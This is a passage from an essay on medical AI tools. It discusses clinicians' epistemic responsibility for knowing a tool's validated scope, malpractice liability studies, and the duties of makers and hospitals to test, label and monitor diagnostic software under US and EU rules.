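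Holm answers the charge that post hoc explanations are unfaithful by arguing that science often explains with simplified models. The ideal gas law isn't strictly true of any real gas, but it helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. The comparison is good, but physicists know when the gas law fails, for example at very high pressures, while users of a post hoc explanation rarely know when it stops matching the tool. The explanation method therefore needs a validated scope of its own. Holm himself says the challenge is to develop explanations that meet the standards of validated scientific models.

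The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi would use explanations mainly to audit tools for flaws and bias, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. She warns that advice that seems transparent can cause overconfidence. The COVID-19 example fits her proposal. An auditor can examine hundreds of maps, suspect the printed labels, cover them and see whether the predictions change, but a clinician with one map and a patient waiting can't do any of this.

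### Simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid unfaithful explanations by using models that people can follow directly, such as a short decision tree. She denies that these are necessarily less accurate than opaque ones.

Grote sympathises with her but thinks the case for simple models has limits. The breakthroughs in diagnosing disease from images all came from deep learning, and he doubts that a decision tree or a regression formula could match the best deep learning systems. A decision tree with enough branches is also hard to follow. He cites research in which people struggled to spot errors even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in.

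Many so-called interpretable tools in medicine are deep networks with some understandable parts. Grote examines one by Barnett and colleagues that compares a suspicious area on a mammogram with typical examples, based partly on outlines drawn by radiologists. Its AUROC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote couldn't tell how much the design had reduced accuracy, because the tool hadn't been compared with an unrestricted deep network. Nor had anyone shown that it led doctors to make fewer mistakes. He also questions the distinction between built-in and post hoc explanations, since it isn't clear why building a map into the network's last layers would make it more faithful than adding it on top.

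Grote nevertheless prefers these mixed designs. In medicine, he would rather have a tool that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily across hospitals than one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. Mattioli and Pelillo cite more recent work in which interpretable models matched the best opaque ones, so the choice may not always be necessary.

A simple model makes some limits easier to see. A doctor who can read every branch of a decision tree will notice if no branch takes pregnancy into account. To learn whether the tree works for pregnant women, she still has to find out whether anyone has tested it on them.

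## What clinicians ought to know and check

A doctor doesn't need to understand how a tool works to find out whether anyone has tested it on pregnant women. How hard she should try to find out is a question about her epistemic responsibility, meaning what a person ought to find out, check or disclose before she or others act on a belief. Doctors already have many duties of this kind, such as asking whether a patient is allergic to penicillin before prescribing it.

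Ignorance is blameworthy when a person doesn't know something because she skipped a step that others could reasonably expect of her. Asking about allergies takes a few seconds, so a doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking can't use her ignorance as an excuse if the drug harms her patient. She can't fairly be blamed for the harm if she did ask and the patient had never reacted to anything.

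### Depending on sources one can't check

Not understanding how a tool works isn't blameworthy in itself. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that people depend on experts whose reasoning they can't check. Hanhart and Zohar take from him that this dependence is a normal part of knowledge, not a defect. A surgeon who operates because of a pathologist's report usually couldn't work out how the pathologist recognised the cancer.

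According to Hardwig, reliance on an expert rests on the expert's character and membership in a community that punishes incompetence. Software has no character, and no professional body can discipline it. A clinician therefore needs another reason to expect a tool to work well for her patient. The most direct reason is that the tool has done well in tests on similar patients.

She doesn't have to collect that evidence alone. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) discuss when people have enough control over a medical AI system to be responsible for what it does. One condition is that at least one person involved, and ideally more, understands what the system can really do and knows she is morally responsible for its behaviour. A hospital could meet this condition by asking one radiologist to learn the limits of its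 imaging software. But that radiologist may never see the six-year-old in the emergency department, and the emergency doctor may never have heard of the age limit. Meeting the condition isn't enough to protect the child unless the radiologist's knowledge reaches the doctor.

### Three versions of the same mistake

The emergency doctor sent the child home with pneumonia because software meant for adults had marked nothing on the X-ray. How much blame she deserves depends on where she could have learned about the age limit.

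Suppose a clinician relied on software to read a child's X-ray. The words "adults only" appeared beside every result, but she had stopped reading them. She is clearly at fault, because the information was in front of her and she could easily have used it. She would deserve more blame if she had read the words and relied on the software anyway. The hospital shares the fault, because it ran the software on a child's X-ray.

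Suppose the limit appeared only in a manual that the radiology department kept and nobody in the emergency department had opened. Few people would expect a doctor to look for it in the middle of a shift. But she had used the software for a year and could have asked a radiologist at any time which patients it was for. Her colleagues' failure to ask is a weak excuse, since a whole department can be careless. She is less at fault than if she had ignored a warning on the screen, and more of the blame falls on whoever put the limit where the software's users wouldn't see it.

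The maker may never have stated an age limit, since most of the intended-use statements that van Leeuwen and colleagues analyzed didn't describe the patients. In that case, she couldn't have looked it up and isn't to blame for not knowing it, but she may still be at fault for assuming that there wasn't one. She knew that the patient was six, and doctors learn early that results in adults often don't hold for children. That gave her a reason to ask whether anyone had tested the software on children and, if she got no answer, to disregard its output when reading the X-ray.

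A nurse who received an alert from the first Epic Sepsis Model had no comparable reason to ask about the effect of antibiotic orders. How much a clinician is at fault therefore depends partly on whether she already knew something that should have made her question the tool.

### The comparison with prescribing

Hanhart and Zohar think clinicians should learn about diagnostic tools the way they learn about drugs. A prescriber has to know a drug's indications (the conditions it is for), its contraindications (the patients who shouldn't take it) and its harms, but not how it is made. The table extends the comparison to doses and interactions.

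| For a drug | For a prediction tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indications | The patients, equipment and question it is for | IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with one camera model |
| Contraindications | Patients for whom it is unsuitable | The European certificate for Lunit INSIGHT CXR starts at age 14 |
| Side effects | Known kinds of error | Chest X-ray software may mistake a small child's thymus for an enlarged heart |
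| Dose | The cut-off score | To find 60 percent of septic patients with Epic's second model, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory 37 |
| Interactions | Other care that changes the output | An antibiotic order could raise the score of Epic's first model |

The comparison sets a sensible level of detail. A doctor could learn most of the right-hand column in a few minutes, none of it requires understanding neural networks, and an examiner could test her on it.

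A contraindication usually rests on evidence of danger, whereas a tool may be safe for a group that its tests left out. The certificate for Lunit's software excluded nine-year-olds, but the software later did well on them in Freiburg. A doctor who treats every untested group as a contraindication will forgo some useful results, though she can't know in advance which ones.

Public documents for many cleared devices don't include the tool's performance by age or sex, so a doctor who looks for its limits may learn only that they are unknown. She should still remember this when she sees an unusual patient.

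A clinician's knowledge of a tool can go out of date. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, point out that an AI model's performance can decline as patients and diseases change, and can vary between the places that use it. The hospital may also replace its scanner, or the vendor may issue a new version with a different label, as Eyenuk did.

Deciding to prescribe a drug gives a doctor a natural moment to think about contraindications, but software often produces a prediction for every case automatically. The emergency doctor never decided to use an adult tool on a child, because the result was already on the screen when she opened the X-ray.

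### Three competences

Hanhart and Zohar propose three competences for clinicians who work with such tools. For each, they describe behaviour that a supervisor could observe.

| Competence | What it involves | Behaviour that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated reliance | Judging how far to rely on this output for this patient, whatever trust the maker, regulator or hospital deserves | She states which population the tool was validated on and whether her patient belongs to it, and names a condition under which she wouldn't rely on the output |
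| Awareness of distributed epistemic labour | Working out which parts of a conclusion came from people and which from software, and whether she can vouch for each | She maps what algorithms contributed to a diagnosis and identifies the last point at which someone exercised independent judgment |
| Vigilance towards confidence-masked uncertainty | Examining a confident output, or one that agrees with her, as carefully as one that disagrees | She takes a case in which the algorithm confirmed her view and explains what the confirmation did and didn't establish |

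The resident with the 58-year-old patient could show calibrated reliance by explaining that the IDx-DR trial enrolled adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, like her patient. She might add that she wouldn't rely on a negative result in someone with persistent blurred vision, because the trial excluded people with that symptom.

Awareness of who contributed what would stop a doctor from counting a nurse's worry and CONCERN's red circle as two separate warnings.

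The third competence addresses the loss of hesitation as a cue to slow down. An experienced doctor hesitates and slows down when a spot on the retina is ambiguous. A tool can return a probability of 0.94 for the same spot even if its probabilities are badly wrong for this camera or this kind of patient, and the doctor may then feel no need to slow down.

Hanhart and Zohar emphasise that these competences are knowledge, which teachers can convey and examiners can test, rather than a general habit of reflection. But a doctor can have the knowledge and not use it. If anyone had asked the emergency doctor whether software for adults suited a six-year-old, she would probably have answered correctly, but nothing made her think of the question. An examination can't detect this problem because it supplies the question.

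### Whether this asks too much

One objection is that clinicians have little time, and learning about a tool and checking its predictions could cancel the benefit of having it. Guidance in Britain's National Health Service requires a human to make the final decision when AI is involved. Habli and colleagues describe how this puts the clinician in an awkward position. If she checks everything, she repeats much of the work the tool was supposed to save. If she doesn't, she gives up some control and relies on the tool's longer-term record, and she may still be blamed when it fails.

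Lack of time is a strong objection to requiring clinicians to recheck every output, but a much weaker one to requiring them to know a tool's scope. Suppose a radiologist uses five tools and reads 3,000 X-rays a year. Spending an hour a year on the limits of each tool would take five hours, and glancing at each patient's age and history for two seconds would add less than two hours. Rechecking every output for two minutes would take 100 hours.

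Some clinicians can't meet even the lighter duty. Hanhart and Zohar note that nurses, radiographers and technicians work with the same systems as doctors but have less power to act on their doubts. One respondent to a pilot survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) objected that holding professionals responsible works only if they have a viable option not to use the tool. This seems right, since a nurse whose hospital requires her to follow a risk score may have done all she can once she has reported that the score doesn't seem to fit her patient.

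The equipment and images available also limit what a clinician can check. Lebovitz and colleagues studied three radiology departments, and radiologists seriously questioned the tool's results in only one, the department with chest CT scans. Lebovitz uses the term "interrogation practices" for this effortful work of relating their own judgment to the tool's results. Radiologists in the other two departments tended to accept or dismiss results without examining them, which she calls "unengaged augmentation" and found to be no different in effect from automation.

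Hanhart and Zohar attribute the difference to the images, because a single X-ray of a hand gives a radiologist very little to investigate. That is plausible, but the departments may also have differed in other ways. Hanhart and Zohar suspect time matters too, which the study wasn't designed to measure.

A radiologist who has only one hand X-ray can hardly be blamed for not investigating an unexplained result. But she can still ask whether the tool was tested on children of the patient's age, because she doesn't need more images to find out. Checking a tool's scope is therefore most valuable when its outputs are hardest to check.

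### Keeping the ability to judge without the tool

A clinician who decides that a tool doesn't suit her patient needs to be able to work without it. Two colonoscopy studies, both described by Hanhart and Zohar, tested whether working with AI weakens that ability. Colonoscopists look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

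Budzyń and colleagues (2025) conducted an observational study at several centres of examinations that endoscopists performed without AI. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of these examinations before they began using AI regularly and in 22.4 percent afterwards. If the patients in the two periods were alike, the endoscopists missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found them. But the patients may have differed, and detection may have been changing for other reasons.

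Pedersen and colleagues (2026) followed endoscopists through a period with AI and then withdrew it. Inexperienced endoscopists found more adenomas while the system was running, and their results afterwards didn't differ significantly from their results beforehand. The last phase was fairly small, so the trial could have missed a modest decline in detection.

The studies may also have measured different things. Budzyń's endoscopists were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, whereas Pedersen's had stopped. Hanhart and Zohar think clinicians may look less closely while they are used to having help, and that this effect may not last. Neither study shows that using AI permanently reduces skill.

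The beginners in Pedersen's study didn't seem to learn anything lasting from the tool, which raises a different worry about trainees. Hanhart and Zohar use the term "never-skilling" for a trainee's failure to develop a skill at all. They recommend that trainees record their own reading before they see the tool's, and that a supervisor settle disagreements. Reading first gives trainees practice and an opinion to compare with the tool's output. It may not reduce accuracy, since a randomised trial with written cases and a language model found much the same accuracy whether the participants' own opinion or the model's output came first.

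### When the clinician and the tool disagree

Philosophers have long argued about what to do when someone equally competent disagrees with you. On the equal weight view, you should give their judgment as much weight as your own and become less confident. On the steadfast view, you may reasonably keep your opinion. Two doctors who disagree can explain their reasons to each other, and one may discover a mistake, but a doctor can't do this with an opaque tool. She also can't simply average its confidence with her own, because the tool's 80 percent may not mean the same as hers, and many neural networks are overconfident.

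Both views start from the assumption that the two parties are equally competent. Whether a tool is as competent as the doctor depends on the kind of patient, so she should first ask whether this patient is within its scope. The invented accuracies used earlier show how much this matters. Let c be the chance that the clinician is right and t the chance that the tool is right. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and their errors are unrelated, then when they disagree

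chance that the tool is right = t(1 − c) / (t(1 − c) + c(1 − t)).

The clinician is right in 80 percent of cases. Within its scope, the tool is right in 92 percent of cases, and so in 74 percent of its disagreements with the clinician. Outside its scope, those figures fall to 55 and 23 percent. When the two disagree, the clinician will therefore be right more often by deferring to the tool only for patients within its scope.

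A disagreement between the clinician and the tool is weak evidence that the patient is outside the tool's scope. They disagree on 25 percent of patients within scope and 47 percent of those outside it. If one patient in ten is outside, a disagreement raises the chance from 10 to 17 percent that this patient is outside. That justifies checking the patient's age and history, but not dismissing the tool.

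Often the doctor can get more evidence instead of choosing between her own reading and the software's. If the software flags a brain bleed that she can't see, asking a colleague to look is worthwhile even if the software is right in only one such case in 20. Operating because of the flag alone would be justified only if the software were right much more often.

A doctor who relies on a tool's prediction may have to explain why to the patient. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, argues that patients accept a doctor's authority partly because she can give reasons for her judgment if they ask. He accepts that a tool's accuracy is often enough, but thinks some medical decisions, perhaps most, need more transparency. A doctor who defers to a tool can at least tell the patient how often it is right for people like him. If she doesn't know whether anyone has tested it on such people,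 she has no good reason to give him.

### Using a tool outside its scope on purpose

Habli and colleagues warn of "scope creep", in which people overestimate a device that regulators approved for screening or triage and start using it for diagnosis. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, but a doctor may also want to try a use they know is untested.

Smith and Ives asked 42 people in Britain in 2024 what professional guidance on AI should contain. One proposed rule was that healthcare professionals should use an AI only for the purpose its makers designed it for. Twenty-eight respondents called the rule essential, eight called it important and one thought it unimportant. The written comments were more divided. Some respondents feared that the rule would stifle innovation, and one compared using an AI for other purposes to prescribing diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others thought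 it safer to stick to the intended use because someone had most likely evaluated it. Even respondents who favoured flexibility accepted that other uses were risky, and one suggested requiring ethical approval for them.

Only 13 of the respondents were healthcare professionals, and Smith and Ives don't report that group's ratings separately. The survey therefore shows that thoughtful people disagree about the rule, but it doesn't show how clinicians' views are split.

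A doctor who knows that a tool's label excludes her patient can use it more responsibly than one who hasn't noticed. She could use IDx-DR on a 17-year-old with diabetes and arrange an ordinary eye examination whatever the result. The patient would lose nothing, and the doctor could record whether the two results agreed. If no examination were available, she would have to rely partly on the tool's result, and she should tell the patient that its US authorisation covers only people aged 22 and over.

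### What jurors might hold against a doctor

A doctor can be careless without being legally liable. As Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a patient who sues in the United States or Germany generally has to show that the doctor breached a duty of care and that the breach caused an injury. If the six-year-old had been healthy, the emergency doctor would have been just as careless but would have faced no such claim.

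*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on 23 November that mock jurors judge radiologists more harshly for missing something that AI had flagged. The main study, by Bernstein, Baird and colleagues, appeared in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

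| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and what share of its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, which Bettelheim describes as a missed lung cancer, 78.7 percent of participants sided with the patient when AI had flagged the cancer. Fewer ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. Bernstein suspects people tend to think of AI as "magic" that gets everything right.

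The radiologist was wrong in both cases, so the study shows a penalty for disagreeing with AI and being wrong, a narrower finding than the headline. Participants also judged written cases, while real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides.

Even so, the results imply that radiologists have an incentive to follow the tool when it flags something. If a radiologist overrules a flag and is wrong, a jury may be more hostile to her than if there had been no AI. If she follows a false flag, she usually orders an unnecessary test, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Bernstein worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering more follow-up scans and examinations, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. The incentive is especially unhelpful when a tool is used outside its scope. When software designed for adults flags a two-year-old's heart as enlarged, a doctor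 who recognises the thymus would be right to overrule it, but ordering another test would be legally safer.

A later study by the same group suggests that reading the scan twice could reduce the penalty. In the same brain-bleed case, the share of mock jurors who blamed the radiologist fell from nearly 75 percent to 53 percent when she had done so, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports 282 participants. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI has missed the abnormality. A second reading would also take time that many radiologists don't have.

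Experiments on treatment advice suggest something similar. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor in a story whose treatment had harmed a patient. The doctor had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice about a chemotherapy dose, and the advice was either standard or nonstandard. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new samples, including German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

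| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

A doctor gives a nonstandard dose whether she rejects an AI's standard advice or accepts its nonstandard advice. The American adults and the German physicians rated the doctor who accepted the advice as more reasonable, so the AI's support counted in her favour. The German adults made no clear distinction between the two. All the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so even the least favoured decision seemed fairly reasonable overall.

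None of these mock-jury stories described a patient outside the tool's scope. Mock jurors were more lenient once they knew how often the AI was wrong, so a jury might well excuse a doctor who overruled software designed for adults when treating a child and could explain why. A jury might also blame a doctor who followed the software despite a stated age limit. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

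Doctors' organisations say their members may be blamed whether they follow an AI tool's advice or reject it. The British organisation Medical Protection warns that a doctor who rejects good advice risks an allegation of negligence, and one who follows bad advice may become a "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its advice (NewsBreak, *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). It also wants protection for physicians when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*).

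Protecting doctors who decline a tool's advice would weaken the incentive to follow every flag and make it easier to overrule a tool that doesn't suit the patient. Protecting doctors who follow a tool's advice needs more care, because covering those who ignore a clearly stated age limit would give doctors less reason to learn the limit.

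## What designers, vendors and hospitals owe to users

A doctor can learn a tool's limits only if someone has found them and told her. She sees one patient at a time, has no access to the training data, and usually didn't choose the software or decide which scans it runs on. The people who build, sell and install a tool are much better placed to find its limits, so they have duties that her own care can't replace.

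### Knowledge and control

Someone who can foresee a harm and easily prevent it generally ought to do so, especially if the people at risk can't protect themselves. A maker knows which patients' data it used to train the software and what it trained the software to predict, because it chose both. A hospital can test the tool on its past records, and it controls where the results appear. Clinicians often don't have this knowledge or control.

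| Case | What the maker knew | What the hospital could do | What the clinician could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Epic Sepsis Model | How Epic had dated the start of sepsis | Compare the scores with its own records | An alert |
| Algorithm for selecting patients for extra care | The score predicted cost | Compare how ill Black and white patients with equal scores were | A score or a referral |
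| Adult chest X-ray software used on a six-year-old (invented) | It had tested the software only on adults | Stop the software from running on children's X-rays | The child's age |

The last row shows that clinicians still bear some responsibility, because the emergency doctor knew how old her patient was. But one setting in the hospital's system would have protected every child, whereas without it every doctor has to remember the limit on every shift. If a hospital X-rays 1,200 children's chests a year and its doctors remember the limit 95 percent of the time, they will still rely on the software for about 60 children.

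Nickel holds that people who invite a clinician's trust owe her a working tool, which leads to much the same conclusion. The argument from knowledge and control also covers a nurse who has to follow a risk score she never chose to trust.

The AMA applied a similar test in October 2026, in a framework for AI agents that perform clinical tasks. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the AMA tells providers to assign accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

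A small hospital has the authority to switch a tool off but may have too few patients to test it. If the tool detects a disease in 26 of the 30 local patients who have it, its true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 95 percent, so the hospital can't tell whether the tool is good enough. It would have to pool its records with other hospitals' or ask the maker for results from similar hospitals.

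### The duties that follow

| Duty | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the foreseeable use | Test the tool on the kinds of patients and equipment its customers are likely to have | Run the tool on past records before clinicians see any results |
| State the limits | List the groups the tests covered, the groups they left out and the groups on which the tool did badly | Put the limits where the people who use the results will see them |
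| Stop or flag unsuitable cases | Build in checks on age, equipment and image quality | Set the system to run the tool only on suitable cases |
| Monitor | Collect reports of failures from all customers | Compare a sample of outputs with later findings, separately for each group of patients |
| Report changes | Tell customers about new versions, new labels and known faults | Tell staff about new versions, and the maker about new scanners |

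*AI liability*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, divides responsibility in a similar way. It holds developers accountable for their performance claims, known limitations and disclosure of updates, and health systems accountable for local validation and training. It also proposes that a tool shouldn't drive decisions in cases outside its intended use.

The surest way to follow that rule is for the tool to stop unsuitable cases automatically, as IDx-DR already does with poor photographs. A similar check on age would be easy to build, because the patient's date of birth is normally in the record. A check for earlier laser treatment would work only if someone had recorded the treatment where the software could find it. A check on the camera's model name would miss a software update that changed the pictures.

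Blocking a case can also keep a useful tool from patients. A rule that stopped adult chest X-ray software from running on anyone under 14 would have withheld it from the nine-year-olds in Freiburg, even though it worked well on them. A flag would leave the result available, but it protects the patient only if the doctor reads the warning and acts on it.

Users need to know about changes because an update can suddenly put existing patients outside a tool's intended use. For example, a clinic that installed version 2.2.0 of EyeArt without reading the new label would have kept screening people with known mild retinopathy.

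### Uses the maker did not foresee

A maker could fairly object that it can't foresee every use of its product. For example, the designers of software to find lung nodules can't list all the patients, scanners and questions that hospitals will try it on, and testing even the likely ones is expensive.

Many of the uses that cause trouble are easy to foresee. Any company that sells chest X-ray software to general hospitals knows that those hospitals also X-ray children. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt explain in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that European device law already requires makers to identify "reasonably foreseeable misuse" along with the intended use. Makers also have to watch for off-label use after the product goes on sale, and a use that nobody expected at the start becomes foreseeable once customers report it.

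Makers can state what their tests covered without predicting how a tool will be used. For example, a maker may not foresee that a clinic will screen an 88-year-old, but it knows that the oldest person in its trial was 84.

Holding makers responsible for every untested use could also backfire, because they would protect themselves by excluding as many patients as possible. The chest X-ray tool that lists suspected findings but excludes diagnosis may be an example. A label would be more useful if it distinguished patients on whom the tool did badly from patients on whom nobody had tested it. A doctor should disregard the output for the first group but might use it alongside an ordinary examination for the second.

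### What users are in fact told

Makers publish much less than this. Windecker and colleagues found that 877 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 had reached the market through the 510(k) route. A maker using this route must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but doesn't necessarily have to test it on patients.

For 259 of the 505 devices with a reported clinical performance study, the public documents don't state the study's design. Of the other studies, 193 were retrospective (they used existing data), 41 followed patients forward without randomisation, and 12 were randomised. The documents give a sensitivity for only 183 of the 505 devices, so a doctor who looks up one of them will usually not find this basic figure.

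Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of them within about 14 months of authorisation. Recalls were less common among devices with a reported study (13 of 505, or 2.6 percent) than among devices documented as having none (17 of 218, or 7.8 percent). This difference may not be due to testing. Makers recalled 12 percent of products that combined software with hardware but only 2 percent of software-only products, which could explain the difference if the hardware products were also less likely to have a clinical study.

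Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials of 1,357 devices authorised by early December 2025. They could link 34 devices to a trial, and 12 of those had results in a peer-reviewed journal. Only three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Most of the other trials measured accuracy.

Three is probably an undercount. The researchers traced registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries and used automated searches to find publications, so they could have missed trials that began after a device was cleared. They also note that the FDA receives reports it doesn't publish.

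Not every tool needs an outcome trial. If a tool detects retinopathy as well as a specialist does, doctors already have good reason to think early detection helps, because they know the treatment works. To judge whether a tool suits a particular patient, a doctor needs to know how accurate it is in similar patients, but only nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup.

Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence largely to incentives. Investors reward start-ups for getting clearance, and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit. A company that runs a large trial therefore bears the cost and the risk of a bad result but gains little.

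Labelling is particularly poor for use in children, for whom adult imaging tools are often less accurate. Laborie and colleagues cite a review that found only four of 213 radiology products (2 percent) clearly labelled for use in children, while most of the rest had missing or unclear information. Carey reports in *Physicians prod U.S. FDA for pediatric AI regulatory carveout* that a separate study by Zapotoczny and colleagues found a specific paediatric label on 18 of 723 radiology devices.

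Even a paediatric label is weak evidence that anyone has tested the tool on children. Laborie and colleagues report these figures for 149 AI devices that had such a label in 2024:

| Validation data | Devices |
|---|---|
| Included children | 28 |
| Adults only | 22 |
| No information | 99 |

A doctor who checks that a tool's label covers children before relying on it may still be using the tool outside its validated scope. She has done what anyone could reasonably ask, so the fault lies with whoever wrote or accepted the label.

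Zapotoczny and colleagues explain that American device rules set no standard for labelling by age, and that different parts of the FDA define "pediatric" differently. They want standard age labels, and they want makers that market a device for all ages to report how it performs in children, or at least to justify not doing so.

### Three promises

Kelly proposes that an AI tool should come with three promises, each backed by evidence that someone other than the maker checks.

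| Promise | What the maker has to show | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The tool's stated probabilities match what happens in its intended use | Accuracy or calibration departs materially from its level at deployment |
| Scope and equity | Whom and what the tool is for, with its accuracy and calibration in each relevant group | A group's results depart materially from their level at deployment |
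| Shift and uncertainty | The tool becomes less certain, or gives no answer, when the data are unfamiliar | Its measures of uncertainty depart materially from their level at deployment |

The vendor or developer produces the evidence. The hospital's governance staff and its clinical safety officer check it before the tool goes into use, then once a year and whenever the software or the patient population changes. If the tool does not perform as promised, they can have it recalibrated, remove a group from its stated scope or suspend it. Kelly calls this arrangement "contractual", meaning a professional understanding rather than a way of assigning legal liability.

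The proposal gives each task to someone able to do it, and it makes otherwise unnoticed failures visible to people who can respond. Its weakness is that the hospital compares each group's results with that group's results at deployment, so no promise would be broken if a tool that did badly on elderly patients from the first day continued to do so. The hospital needs to set a minimum level of performance for each group before it buys the tool. Kelly acknowledges that many of the measures have no accepted threshold and that some subgroups are too small to analyze.

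Kelly illustrates the promises with PrISM, a prototype he helped develop that screens referrals to a Danish online clinic for mild to moderate depression and anxiety. Its predicted probabilities differ from the observed outcomes by about four percentage points on average. It could pass a case to a person whenever its uncertainty was higher than in 95 percent of the validation cases.

When errors were added to the patients' data, PrISM's measure of uncertainty rose, as the third promise requires. But a patient can be unsuitable for the tool even when the data are correct. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, might fill in the questionnaire carefully and give answers that look just like those of a person with depression. Nothing in those answers would raise the measure of uncertainty, so the hospital would still need the second promise, with its plain statement of whom the tool is for.

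### Off-label use and who answers for it

American and European law treat off-label use differently. In the United States, federal law lets doctors use a legally marketed device for a condition its label doesn't cover in caring for a patient, but it generally bars the maker from promoting such uses. A hospital that runs software meant for adults on children's X-rays therefore doesn't break device law, although a patient who is harmed may still sue.

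European law places more of the responsibility on whoever changes a device's use. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a person or organisation that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can become bound by the manufacturer's obligations. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will also require hospitals to use high-risk systems according to the provider's instructions. A hospital that made a policy of using adult software on children would be in a much weaker legal position under these rules than in the United States. It is less clear how these rules apply to one doctor's decision about one patient, because national law governs medical practice.

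In *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, Davis argues that the American system doesn't support the proper use of these devices. She doubts that non-binding FDA guidance is enough, and would combine formal federal rules with state and private regulation.

Whitney and colleagues think that off-label use in medical imaging can be ethically problematic, but that a complete ban would deny some patients a benefit. They compare three models of responsibility and favour a collective, forward-looking one. Under this model, developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients work out in advance what each should do to make a use safe, rather than looking for someone to blame after an injury.

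If a hospital wants to try adult chest X-ray software on older children, the maker could supply any results it has for teenagers. The radiology department could run the software on last year's X-rays and compare its marks with the radiologists' reports. Doctors could then use the software alongside their own reading and record any disagreements, and the hospital could tell parents that this use is new.

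Collective responsibility could lead to the "responsibility vacuum" described earlier unless the hospital assigns every task to a named person. Whitney and colleagues call patients or their representatives the most important participants. That makes sense for deciding which risks are acceptable, but a child's parents can't check the software, so their agreement doesn't relieve anyone else of their duties.

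### Current rules in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from FDA device regulation. To be exempt, the software must support a health professional's decision and must not analyze medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them. This last condition resembles the Explanation View, but it determines whether a regulator checks the software, not whether a clinician may use it.

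The FDA loosened its reading of the exemption in January 2026, when it revised its guidance on decision support software. It had previously treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions.

When software doesn't go through FDA review, the hospital is the main check on it. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Cognizant, reports that the first Epic Sepsis Model had no FDA clearance because hospitals deployed it as decision support. The model doesn't seem to have met the last condition for exemption, since a nurse who got an alert couldn't see the basis for it.

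A separate federal rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records. According to the AMA's AI principles, it requires developers of record software to make certain information about AI available to physicians and other users. This information effectively states the tool's scope, since it includes the intended patients and users, and the tasks, settings and populations for which the developer cautions against using the tool.

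In December 2025 the federal office responsible for the rule proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation programme. Even if they are removed, a hospital can write the same list into its contract with the vendor.

The AMA also describes a civil rights rule that requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA had opposed the rule when it was proposed, which is understandable, because an individual doctor could not have found the bias in the algorithm that selected patients for extra care.

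Pitts and Hennessy (2026) report in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that new California laws will hold hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI behaves in patient care.

### The European AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act deal directly with what the users of high-risk systems know and do:

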